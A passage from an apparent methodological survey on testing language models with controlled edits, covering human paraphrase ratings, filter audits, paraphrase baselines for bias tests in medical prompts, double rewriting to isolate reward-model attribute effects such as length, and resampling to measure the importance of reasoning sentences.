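Researchers can also restrict the edits so that there is less to judge. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose such restrictions for mathematical reasoning. An edit must change exactly one claim and leave the other claims, the names, the units and the type of claim unchanged. It must not reveal the new answer the researcher expects. Two validators that did not write the edit must both accept it, unless a program can check the claim directly. All of this happens before anyone sees how the model responds.

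The rule also limits the change in form. The researcher counts the fewest words or tokens to insert, delete or replace, and divides by the length of the longer version. The default limit is 0.20. The original sentence in the running example makes two claims, so the researcher would first split it. For the step "Each base-16 digit takes four bits", counted in words:

| Edited step | Change in form | Result |
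|---|---|---|
| "Each base-16 digit takes three bits." | 1/6 = 0.17 | Goes to the validators |
| "Each base-8 digit takes four bits." | 1/6 = 0.17 | Rejected, because it changes what the claim is about |
| "Each base-16 digit does not take four bits." | 3/8 = 0.38 | Rejected as too large, although it changes one claim |

An effect found under these conditions is easy to attribute, because little else has changed. But the rule allows only a narrow set of substitutes. It excludes the change of plan and the full correction, both of which the model might really write at that point. It also cannot be used to test the announcement of 20, since replacing 20 with another number would reveal the expected answer. Shukla and his co-authors have so far published a design with its tests fixed in advance, but no results, so nobody yet knows how many edits would pass or how often the validators would be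 wrong.

### When the judge is related to the other models

Adding a second validator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each wrongly accepts 10% of bad edits, both accept only 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they always fail on the same edits. Models from one family share much of their training, so their errors are likely to overlap. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found that the verdicts of a small and a large judge from the same family differed in accuracy by only 1.4% on average. This supports using the smaller judge, but it is weak evidence that either is right. The smaller judge also rejected unusual rewordings more often, which would create spurious differences.

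A judge related to the editor may accept edits with the faults that the editor tends to produce. A judge related to the model under study brings back the circularity of defining meaning by the model's own output. For example, if the judge and the model both treat "must" and "should" alike, the judge labels replacing one with the other a paraphrase, and the model's answer stays the same. The researcher then reports that the model is robust to rewording, when it missed a change in an obligation.

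Shukla and colleagues therefore require that no judge or validator share a base-model family or a line of instruction training with the model that wrote the reasoning. They do not count a model as independent just because it has a different size or system prompt. They plan to measure how strongly the judge's errors correlate with the writer's when the two are the same model, related models or unrelated models. Revalor and colleagues used a Mistral model as editor and an Anthropic model as judge, and studied models from other developers. A model's name may not show every family it is related to, however. One of the models they studied was a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, so both a Llama judge and a DeepSeek judge would have been related to it.

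## Asking people whether the meaning changed

Researchers use human judgements to check encoders, entailment models and language-model judges because people don't share a base model with the system under study. The human judgements depend on the question, who answers it and how the researcher combines the answers.

### Wording the question

Many questionnaires have people rate how similar two texts are. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" are similar in that they differ by one word and concern the same drug. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observed in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that people tend to call such pairs similar even when the meaning differs. They instead asked raters whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They don't compare ratings from the two questions,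 so how much the choice of question affects ratings is unknown.

Experts who rate similarity can also give little weight to a changed fact. In *What Makes a Good Paraphrase* (Moskvina, Kotnis et al., 2023), seven trained reviewers rated pairs of German news sentences, scoring difference in wording, similarity of content and overall quality separately. In one pair, a fire broke out late on Thursday evening in one sentence and late on Monday evening in the other. The pair still scored 0.60 for content, compared with 0.10 for a pair in which damage of several hundred euros became a million. The score of 0.60 is a fair summary of how much the two reports of the fire have in common, but a researcher can't tell from it whether the day matters.

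| Question | What a high rating means | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "How similar are these texts?" | They share words, a topic or a meaning | A one-word reversal can score high |
| "Do the changes preserve the meaning?" | The rater noticed no important change | Raters decide for themselves what is important |
| "Do both sentences use the same method and announce the same answer?" | The texts match on the experiment's own criterion | Raters must understand the task |

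The last question suits the base-16 problem, but raters also need an instruction for sentences that announce no answer. They should judge naturalness separately from meaning. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), which uses paraphrases to test language models, raters disagreed mostly about whether a sentence sounded natural. If one question covers both, a low score could reflect either clumsy wording or a change in meaning.

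### How human ratings changed a result

Morris and colleagues used their question to check two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes the text's label. The altered text is an adversarial example if it keeps the original meaning but the classifier mislabels it.

Raters saw the original and the altered text side by side, with the changed characters highlighted. Ten people rated each pair, with 100 pairs for each combination of program and review collection. Morris and colleagues set the threshold at an average rating of 4, where raters on the whole agree that the meaning is the same. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

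The team then used human ratings to choose stricter cutoffs for TextFooler. Based on ratings of word pairs, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement. With that rule in place, they generated texts at sentence-similarity cutoffs from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts at each cutoff. They chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also added a grammar checker.

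| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Average rating, Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Average rating, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Success rate on five collections of texts | 85.0% to 95.1% | 5.3% to 14.8% |

The checks on meaning account for most of the fall in success. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, success rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the word cutoff and to 28.7% without the sentence cutoff, but only to 11.6% without the grammar checker. The classifiers date from 2018 and 2019, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models.

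Strict cutoffs also reject good paraphrases, so they don't show that nearly all of the original successes were false. To estimate the share of valid successes directly, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had five people rate TextFooler's output and counted only the texts that kept a similar meaning. Success fell from 96.4% to 41.5% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp reviews. These figures are not directly comparable with those above, because they come from attacks on a different classifier and a looser question about "similar meaning". But the Rotten Tomatoes result suggests that the stricter version of TextFooler misses many valid changes.

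Some texts can also fail badly when the average is above 4. If 80 texts average 4.5 and the other 20 average 2.3, the overall average is still 4.06.

### Why the cutoff of 0.98 cannot be carried over

The 0.98 figure is specific to one encoder, a version of BERT trained on entailment and similarity data. Other encoders distribute their scores differently. In the earlier example about grant funding, SONAR gave a negated sentence 0.98.

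The figure also comes only from raters' judgments of word substitutions that had already passed the word cutoff of 0.9. That cutoff had removed most antonyms, so the sentence cutoff was not tested on them. It was also not tested on paraphrases with a new sentence structure, such as "Every hexadecimal digit needs four binary digits, which makes 20 in total". A cutoff of 0.98 would probably reject that sentence.

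*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) points out that changing one word affects the similarity score less as the text gets longer. A reversal that falls below the cutoff in a ten-word sentence may therefore pass in a long review. Researchers can reuse the procedure of Morris and colleagues, but they have to collect new ratings for each combination of encoder, kind of edit and text length.

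### When a substitute fools the filter

When a classifier changes its answer after an edit that a similarity model has approved, either model could be wrong. In an example from Morris, an entailment model correctly classified "Two men are sitting down" as following from "Two bearded men sit side by side". A program then changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the entailment model correctly switched to "contradiction". The similarity score was 0.93, so a typical test would have counted this correct answer as an error. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example, because it fools the similarity model used to check the edit.

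To find out how common these are, Morris attacked two similarity models directly. A program replaced at least three words with antonyms and looked for versions that still scored above the cutoff. At any given cutoff, ordinary adversarial examples turned up more than twice as often as second-order ones. This is mildly reassuring, but it compares two searches and does not measure the share of errors in any one set of substitutes. The program also tried only antonyms.

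When a filter wrongly accepts some substitutions as paraphrases, its errors are overrepresented among the substitutions that change a model's answer. Suppose a filter accepts 1,000 substitutions, of which 900 are real paraphrases and 100 change the meaning. If 1% of the real paraphrases and 50% of the substitutions that change the meaning also change the model's answer, there are 9 + 50 = 59 changed answers. The filter's error rate is 10% overall but 85% among those 59. Anyone who reports examples of a model failing on paraphrases therefore needs people to check those examples, without telling them which ones changed the answer.

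### Disagreement that does not go away

Raters who disagree may be careless, or they may understand the sentences differently. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested which explanation fits judgements of entailment. They showed 500 sentence pairs to 50 people each and asked how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

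If disagreement were only noise, the ratings of a pair should cluster around one value. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted the rest with both a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually better predicted the ratings they had set aside. In one example, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

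In a smaller, exploratory test, raters given more context disagreed more, with the variance of their ratings rising from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski note that longer texts take more effort to read, which could explain part of the rise. Raters of reasoning steps still need to see the problem, but they also need to know which of its features count.

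Later work on entailment supports the view that disagreement is partly systematic. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) treats disagreement as a property of the population of readers. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) finds that raters tend to accept an entailment when the second sentence adds only a minor detail, such as the source of a claim, or when the two sentences share many words. Both habits affect paraphrase checks, so people can make some of the same mistakes there as an encoder.

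Ratings of paraphrases show similar disagreement. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe 500 pairs of questions that the same four people rated from −5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases). The pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" received ratings of −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 suggests a mild "yes", but none of the four people gave that answer.

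Some of this disagreement comes from stable personal habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that one of the four raters gave low scores to 59.2% of the pairs, while another gave high scores to 79.2%. Across 300 of the question pairs, two raters chose the same score in only 28% of comparisons and were at least four points apart in 33%. A classifier could identify the rater from one score and its written explanation 87.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. These are the habits of only four people, but such habits can distort a comparison between models. If a strict rater labels one model's substitutes and a lenient rater labels another's, the two models will appear to differ even if they don't. Having the same people rate both sets avoids this problem.

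Training can make raters less careless without removing disagreement. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) asked raters whether interviewers had paraphrased any part of what their guests said. Raters first took a 15-minute course with worked examples, and 49% of those who finished it passed. When a guest said "Maybe the money will help" and the host replied "It can't hurt, let's put it that way", 9 of 20 raters called the reply a paraphrase. The reply can mean that the money will help, or that it will make no difference but do no harm. In a sample of 100 annotations, the researchers judged 90% to be at least plausible.

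In most of their data, every pair received at least three ratings, and contested pairs received up to 15. Adding ratings for contested pairs concentrates the effort where it can change the verdict. By their threshold, one dissenter among three or four raters counts as high disagreement, but one among five does not. Researchers can also mix in pairs with known answers, as Wahle did, to tell raters who misunderstood the instructions from those who read a sentence differently.

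### Deciding what to do with contested pairs

The first step is to ask raters for their reasons. In the base-16 problem, a model might write "That makes 20 bits, if every digit takes four." Raters will probably disagree about whether a conditional answer counts as announcing 20. The researcher can settle this by adding a rule to the instructions and having people rate all the pairs again.

If the disagreement remains, the right treatment depends on how the researcher will use the pairs:

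- **Discard contested pairs** when the experiment needs clear examples and has plenty of them, as when paraphrases serve as a control. The conclusion then covers only clear cases, so the researcher should report how many pairs were removed.
- **Keep a graded score** when the substitutes represent what a model usually writes. Removing the ambiguous ones would change the counterfactual distribution.

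A graded score can enter the average effect directly. Let p(t) be the share of raters who say that substitute t differs in meaning from the original. If the substitutes are equally frequent:

weighted effect = Σ p(t) × effect(t) / Σ p(t)

Suppose all raters say that six substitutes differ in meaning from the original, and each has an effect of 0.40. Half of the raters say the same of four others, each with an effect of 0.10. Discarding those four gives an average effect of 0.40, and counting them as different gives 0.28. Weighting each substitute by the share of raters who say it differs gives (6 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.10) / (6 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.325. Reporting all three figures shows how much the result depends on the ambiguous cases.

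Adding more raters will not help if none of them knows the subject. Many people would accept "severe chest pain" as a paraphrase of "crushing chest pain", but a clinician may treat "crushing" as a sign of a heart attack. Someone without medical training may also reject a correct paraphrase because they don't know that "myocardial infarction" means "heart attack". A clinician should therefore judge reworded medical cases, including the kind that Yang and colleagues used to measure the effect of rewording alone. There is little direct evidence that expertise helps. In *Say It Another Way*, agreement was low on paraphrases into African American English, and none of the raters had formal expertise in the dialect. Lack of expertise may explain the low agreement, but the study had no expert group for comparison.

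### Auditing a filter with a sample

People can rarely check every substitute, so they check a random sample. If they find 5 errors among 100 substitutes, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be well above or below that. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. With p as the observed rate, n as the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

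For p = 0.05 and n = 100, this is (0.0692 ± 0.0468) / 1.0384, or about 2% to 11%. With 20 errors in 400, the estimate is still 5%, but the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%. With no errors in 100, the interval is 0 to about 4%. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the raters or the possibility that another group of raters would have judged differently.

A researcher should sample the accepted and rejected substitutes separately, because each group can contain a different kind of error. If the filter keeps substitutes that differ in meaning, spurious differences can appear among the accepted ones and missed differences among the rejected ones. If it keeps paraphrases, the reverse is true.

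Suppose a filter labels 200 of 1,000 resamples as different in meaning and keeps them, and rejects the other 800 as paraphrases. People check 100 from each group and find 5 errors in both:

| Group | Size | Errors in 100 checked | Estimated errors in the group | Range from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as different | 200 | 5 | 10 spurious differences | 4 to 22 |
| Rejected as paraphrases | 800 | 5 | 40 missed differences | 17 to 89 |

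The filter kept about 190 substitutes that really differ and missed about 40, or 17% of the 230. If the 190 is exact, the interval for the rejected group implies that the filter missed between 8% and 32%. Auditing only the accepted group would show that 95% of its substitutes were correct, but would not detect the missed ones. A random sample of 100 from all 1,000 would be little better, since it would include only about 20 accepted substitutes. Raters should receive both samples in one shuffled list, without the filter's verdicts, so that those verdicts can't influence their own.

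## Separating the effect of meaning from the effect of wording

A substitute that changes the meaning exactly as intended still changes other features of the text. For example, replacing "she" with "they" also turns "is" into "are". *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out that comparing female and neutral pronouns therefore partly measures a difference in verb agreement. Larger edits also alter length, punctuation and tone. All of these differences affect a language model's output, so a change in the output may come from the wording instead of the meaning.

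One of the two main remedies is to reword the original without changing its meaning and check whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than the rewording. The other is to have a language model rewrite the text twice, so that both texts in the comparison have the same side effects of rewriting.

### The paraphrase baseline

The paraphrase baseline is the change in output caused by rewording alone. Yang and colleagues measure it as follows:

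1. Make the targeted edit in each prompt. Count the tokens that it inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original while changing about the same share of tokens. The model gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If all of them miss, keep the closest attempt that does not exceed the target.
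3. Record the probabilities that the model under study gives to each answer for the original, the edited prompt and the paraphrase.
4. For each prompt, compute how far the edit and the paraphrase each move these probabilities, and subtract one from the other.
5. Test whether the average difference is greater than zero.

With d as a measure of divergence, the difference for prompt i is:

Δᵢ = d(originalᵢ, editedᵢ) − d(originalᵢ, paraphraseᵢ)

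Yang and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Jensen-Shannon divergence for d. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of the two distributions with their midpoint and averages the results, so it is the same in both directions and never infinite.

In the earlier example, an edit that lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 had a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.051. If a paraphrase lowers it only to 0.90, its divergence is 0.017, and the difference Δ is 0.034. If Δ averages 0.010 over 100 prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, its standard error is 0.005, so the average is two standard errors above zero. If the edit had no more effect than the paraphrase, an average at least that high would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

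In one case, the gender swap changed one of the 58 tokens in a patient's message, or 1.7%. The matching paraphrase also changed one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache".

Matching the share of tokens changed matters because larger rewordings have larger effects. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by paraphrases from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens could therefore have a real effect and still show a flip rate no higher than that of a paraphrase that changes 40%.

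### Results on medical texts

In the exam-question experiment mentioned earlier, a gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, and a paraphrase changed 14.1%. Yang and colleagues had removed questions in which gender was clinically relevant, so the answers should not have depended on it. For a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. The larger model's gap of about 13 questions is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.038), and so is its gap in Jensen-Shannon divergence (p = 0.016). The larger model therefore showed a small sensitivity to gender beyond its sensitivity to rewording.

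Yang and colleagues also reanalysed MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 patient descriptions developed by Gourabathina and colleagues, who had reported that changes to gender and style influenced language models more than human experts. The models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to visit a clinic, and whether to use resources such as laboratory tests. One edit swapped the patient's gender, another removed it, a third added uncertain phrases such as "I think", and a fourth added colourful language such as exclamations.

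With two models and five measures of change, there were 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. Running many tests produces some false positives, so Yang and colleagues divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12, the number of tests in each group. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model. On the question about managing the problem at home, colourful language changed the smaller model's answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question with either model.

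The matching worked much better for small edits than for large ones. Of the 200 paraphrases for the gender edits, 196 came within half a point of the target. But among edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 had a paraphrase that close, and all the others changed too few tokens. When a paraphrase changes too little, the targeted edit is more likely to have a larger effect than the paraphrase. This bias makes the null results for uncertain language more convincing, but it weakens the evidence for colourful language. Half of the paraphrases for colourful language reached at least 97% of their target, so Yang and colleagues doubt that the mismatch explains the whole effect.

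A simpler baseline is sampling noise, the variation in a model's answers when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each edited one, then shuffled the answers between the two groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline. Sampling noise is too weak a control because it doesn't include the effect of new wording. Part of the gap may also arise because the sampling-noise test used sampled answers, while the paraphrase test mostly used next-token probabilities.

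A strict baseline could also hide real effects. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases with the smaller model and 96% with the larger one, far above the baseline. When they made the patient one year older, only one of the five measures was significant for the smaller model, and barely (p = 0.046).

### Why a small shift can be better evidence than a large one

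Divergences and flip rates measure the size of a change but not its direction. Yang and colleagues measured direction with Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave two models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. The outcome was the log-odds of "professor", ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of that answer. They then swapped the gender in each biography and fitted:

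change in log-odds = β × d + error

Here d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, so a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. If there were no effect, the chance of such a result would be far below one in a billion billion.

Yet the answers hardly changed. With the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. A drop of 0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to 38%, but most biographies were far from 50%. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and a drop from 15 to 14.5 leaves the probability of "professor" above 99.999%.

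An invented example shows how an effect can be consistent without being larger than the effect of rewording. Suppose rewording raises the log-odds by 2 in half of 100 texts and lowers them by 2 in the other half. The targeted edit causes the same disturbance and also lowers every text by 0.5:

| | Shift after rewording | Shift after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 texts | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| 50 texts | −2.0 | −2.5 |
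| Average size, ignoring direction | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average, counting direction | 0 | −0.5 |

Comparing the sizes of the changes shows no difference between the two columns, but averaging the signed changes reveals the −0.5, because the disturbances cancel and the consistent part remains. The standard error of that average is 0.2 with 100 texts and 0.03 with 4,472. If the edit and the rewording each instead move half of the texts up by 3 and half down by 3, the edit may change many answers without providing any evidence that its meaning matters.

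A consistent direction is not sufficient evidence of an effect of meaning, because a paraphrasing model also changes wording in consistent ways. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated a study of Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, with the older model GPT-2 Large. The probability of refusing pain treatment differed significantly in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, but paraphrasing also shifted that probability significantly in 18 of 28 comparisons. The Bias-in-Bios design protects against this problem because it makes a similar number of swaps from male to female and from female to male. If swapping words made every biography sound slightly less like a professor's, that shift would be the same in both directions and largely cancel out of β.

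Direction also matters when interpreting the results on DiscrimEval, which tests for discrimination in decisions such as whether to approve a request. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age had a significant effect against the paraphrase baseline. But Yang and colleagues tested only the size of the shifts here, not their direction, which can miss a consistent shift, as in the invented example. A better test would compare the average signed shift after each change with the average after its paraphrases.

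### Objections to the paraphrase baseline

Paraphrases that alter the meaning make the baseline too high. Suppose rewording that preserves meaning changes 10% of answers, but one paraphrase in ten drops a symptom and changes the answer half of the time. The measured baseline is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. A gender swap that changes 14% of answers would look no different from rewording, although its effect is four percentage points larger than that of rewording that preserves meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their tests conservative, so a significant result is more trustworthy than a null one.

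A null result also does not show that an effect is absent. For the smaller model on the exam questions, the p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the gap of 0.8, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 3 points. If the excess were 3 points, about 28 of the 919 answers would have changed because of gender, which could matter a great deal in a hospital. MedPerturb has only 100 descriptions, so its null results are compatible with larger effects. Researchers should report the confidence interval alongside the test result.

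Changing the baseline can also change the conclusion. Yang and colleagues repeated the MedPerturb tests with an irrelevant sentence at the start of each prompt, "A family member came with me to the appointment." Compared with this baseline, colourful language changed the answer to the home-care question 26 points more often with the smaller model and 10 points more often with the larger one. Uncertain language now had significant effects too, but the gender edits still did not. The style edits changed far more tokens than the added sentence did, so this comparison mostly shows that a large rewrite has more effect than a small addition. The matched paraphrase is the better control for deciding whether style matters, and researchers should choose it before they see the results.

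The method's most sensitive measures require the probability of each possible answer. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, and open-ended text has no simple equivalent. A researcher can instead sample many answers and compare how often each occurs, but the results are noisier.

### Rewriting twice

The paraphrase baseline sets a threshold that an effect must exceed, but it does not correct the estimate of the effect. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a correction for edits written by a language model. They developed it for reward models, which score responses to prompts. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to train a language model. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses with some irrelevant feature, the language model will learn to produce that feature.

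Suppose a researcher wants to know how an attribute of a response, such as its length, affects its score. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses is misleading if the long ones are also more helpful. The researcher could instead ask a language model to shorten each long response and change nothing else, then compare the scores of the two versions. But the model also corrects spelling, removes formatting codes and makes the tone more formal, so the comparison includes the effects of those changes.

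Reber and colleagues therefore discard the original after the first rewrite and compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. Let R be the score, y the original response and Re(y, w) a rewrite that has the attribute if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. The estimated effect of the attribute is:

if y has it: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

if y lacks it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In both cases, the researcher takes the score of the rewrite with the attribute, subtracts the score of the rewrite without it, and averages the difference over all responses.

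One of their tests used an attribute that should not affect the score at all: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. For one of these reviews, the scores were:

| Version | Opening | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
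| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

With a single rewrite, the effect of starting with a vowel appears to be −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. With a double rewrite, it is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The −2.0 came from spelling corrections that the rewriter made without being instructed to. Across the whole collection, adding more errors made the single-rewrite estimate more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

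### When the side effects cancel

Double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the score is the sum of a part that depends on the attribute and on things that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and a part that depends on things that rewriting may change, such as spelling. Second, the side effects of every rewrite come from the same distribution, whichever way the attribute changes.

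Let a(1) and a(0) be the first part of the score with and without the attribute, s the contribution of the original's style, and b the average contribution of the rewriter's style. For an original that has the attribute, the two methods give on average:

single rewrite: [a(1) + s] − [a(0) + b] = a(1) − a(0) + (s − b)

double rewrite: [a(1) + b] − [a(0) + b] = a(1) − a(0)

If the first assumption fails, the estimate is still meaningful but narrower in scope. For example, if a reward model penalises spelling errors more heavily in long responses, double rewriting measures the effect of length in well-spelled text, which may differ from its effect in the original responses.

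It is more serious when the second assumption fails. Reber and colleagues publish an example in which an answer lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. When they asked for negative sentiment, the rewriter changed this to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the positive claim and scored 0.109. The estimated effect of 0.070 therefore combines the effect of a more negative tone with that of a reversed claim. Rewriting twice cannot remove this side effect, because only one of the two rewrites reverses the claim.

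The method also needs originals that clearly have or lack the attribute. One answer was labeled as having negative sentiment, although it called bouillabaisse "one great example" of a seafood soup. It scored 0.100, the positive rewrite scored 0.102, and the second rewrite, which called the soup "a disappointing example", scored 0.051. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of 0.051, while comparing the original with the positive rewrite gives only 0.002, but the second rewrite was far more negative than the original. Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites and avoid collections where the attribute is poorly defined. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains reward models by adding and removing features of responses, has two language models score each rewrite from 1 to 10, with the best scores going to small edits that make the intended change and preserve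 the rest. Scoring additions and removals separately would help reveal side effects that occur in only one direction.

### The apparent preference for long responses

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, defines length bias as a systematic tendency of reward models to favour longer responses by confusing verbosity with quality. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found much larger effects of length when they simply compared long and short responses than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that length bias may be mainly a product of the simple comparisons.

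For example, a short answer about computer storage scored 0.134, a longer rewrite scored 0.174, and a second rewrite that shortened it again scored 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite gives a length effect of 0.040, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.010. Most of the gain remained after the answer was shortened again, so it probably came from the rewriter's tidier presentation.

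*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later used double rewriting and still found that models favoured the more verbose response in 60.1% of pairs. This need not contradict the small average effects in *RATE*, because the 60.1% measures how often the longer response wins, not by how much. The longer responses may also contain more information. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the verbose version adds jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. If a rewriter adds such details when it lengthens a text and removes them when it shortens it, the change in information is another side effect that double rewriting does not cancel.

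Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, reduced this problem by using school mathematics questions, where an answer can become longer and stay correct. They compared concise correct answers, averaging 171 words, and verbose correct answers, averaging 477, with incorrect answers of ordinary length. A reward model unaffected by length would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five models tested did. An older one chose verbose correct answers more often than concise ones, while several newer ones did the opposite, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for long answers. The verbose answers had gone through one more rewrite than the concise ones, so some of the difference could be due to style. But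 the evidence as a whole indicates that length affects scores, that the direction of the effect varies between models, and that simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate its size.

### Adding an attribute and removing it

Averaging all the estimates together can hide a difference between responses that already have the attribute and those that don't. The average treatment effect on the treated measures how much responses with the attribute would lose without it, and the average treatment effect on the untreated measures how much the others would gain from having it. Reber and colleagues found that these two effects can differ substantially.

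The invented film scripts from the earlier section on isolated effects show why. Removing the humour from the funny scripts would lower their scores by 1.4 points on average. Humour adds 3 points to a bleak script but only 1 to an optimistic one. Of the other scripts, 70% are bleak and 30% are optimistic, so adding humour would raise this group's scores by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 points on average. The average effect across all the scripts is 1.9 points, which is too high for the funny scripts and too low for the others.

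The effect to estimate depends on the decision. A developer who worries that training will lead a model to pad its short answers needs to know the effect of adding length to short answers, while one who plans to cut long answers needs to know the effect of shortening them. Both should use responses like the ones their own model writes, because the result depends on what else the responses contain.

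### Choosing between the two remedies

| Situation | Suitable remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule swaps a few words, such as gender terms | Paraphrase baseline, with a test of direction where possible | The edit is small and easy to match |
| A language model changes a broad attribute, such as length or sentiment | Double rewriting | The rewriter's style would otherwise affect only one text |
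| The edit deletes a fact | Paraphrase baseline | A second rewrite would have to invent the missing fact |
| The edit rewrites most of the text | Double rewriting if the attribute is reversible | A paraphrase of matching size may be impossible to write |

A researcher can also combine the two methods by paraphrasing the texts produced by double rewriting, then checking whether the corrected effect is larger than the change that new wording alone ordinarily causes in the model's output.

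Double rewriting would be risky in the base-16 problem. If the first rewrite removed the announcement of 20, the rewriter might solve the problem correctly when asked to announce an answer again, and write 19. The paraphrase baseline is safer. The paraphrases should replace nearly every word of the original sentence, because the change of plan shares no words with it. In the earlier invented results, 30% of rollouts ended in 19 after the original sentence, 35% after the filler and 70% after the change of plan. Suppose five paraphrases of the original give 22%, 27%, 30%, 33% and 38%. Rewording and chance together then move the result by up to 8 points. The 40-point effect of the change of plan is well beyond that range, but the 5-point effect of the filler is within it.

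## Measuring the importance of a reasoning sentence by resampling

In the running example, a researcher writes the substitutes by hand. *Thought Anchors* describes a way to measure the importance of every sentence in a chain of thought by having the model write the substitutes. Bogdan and colleagues define a sentence's counterfactual importance as how far the model's answers shift when it writes something with a different meaning in that sentence's place.

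### The procedure

For each sentence S, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Keep the text up to and including S, have the model continue it 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Keep only the text before S and have the model continue that 100 times. The first new sentence of each rollout is the substitute, T.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between S and each T with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Discard the rollouts where it is 0.8 or higher.
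4. Compare the answers in the remaining rollouts with those recorded after S:

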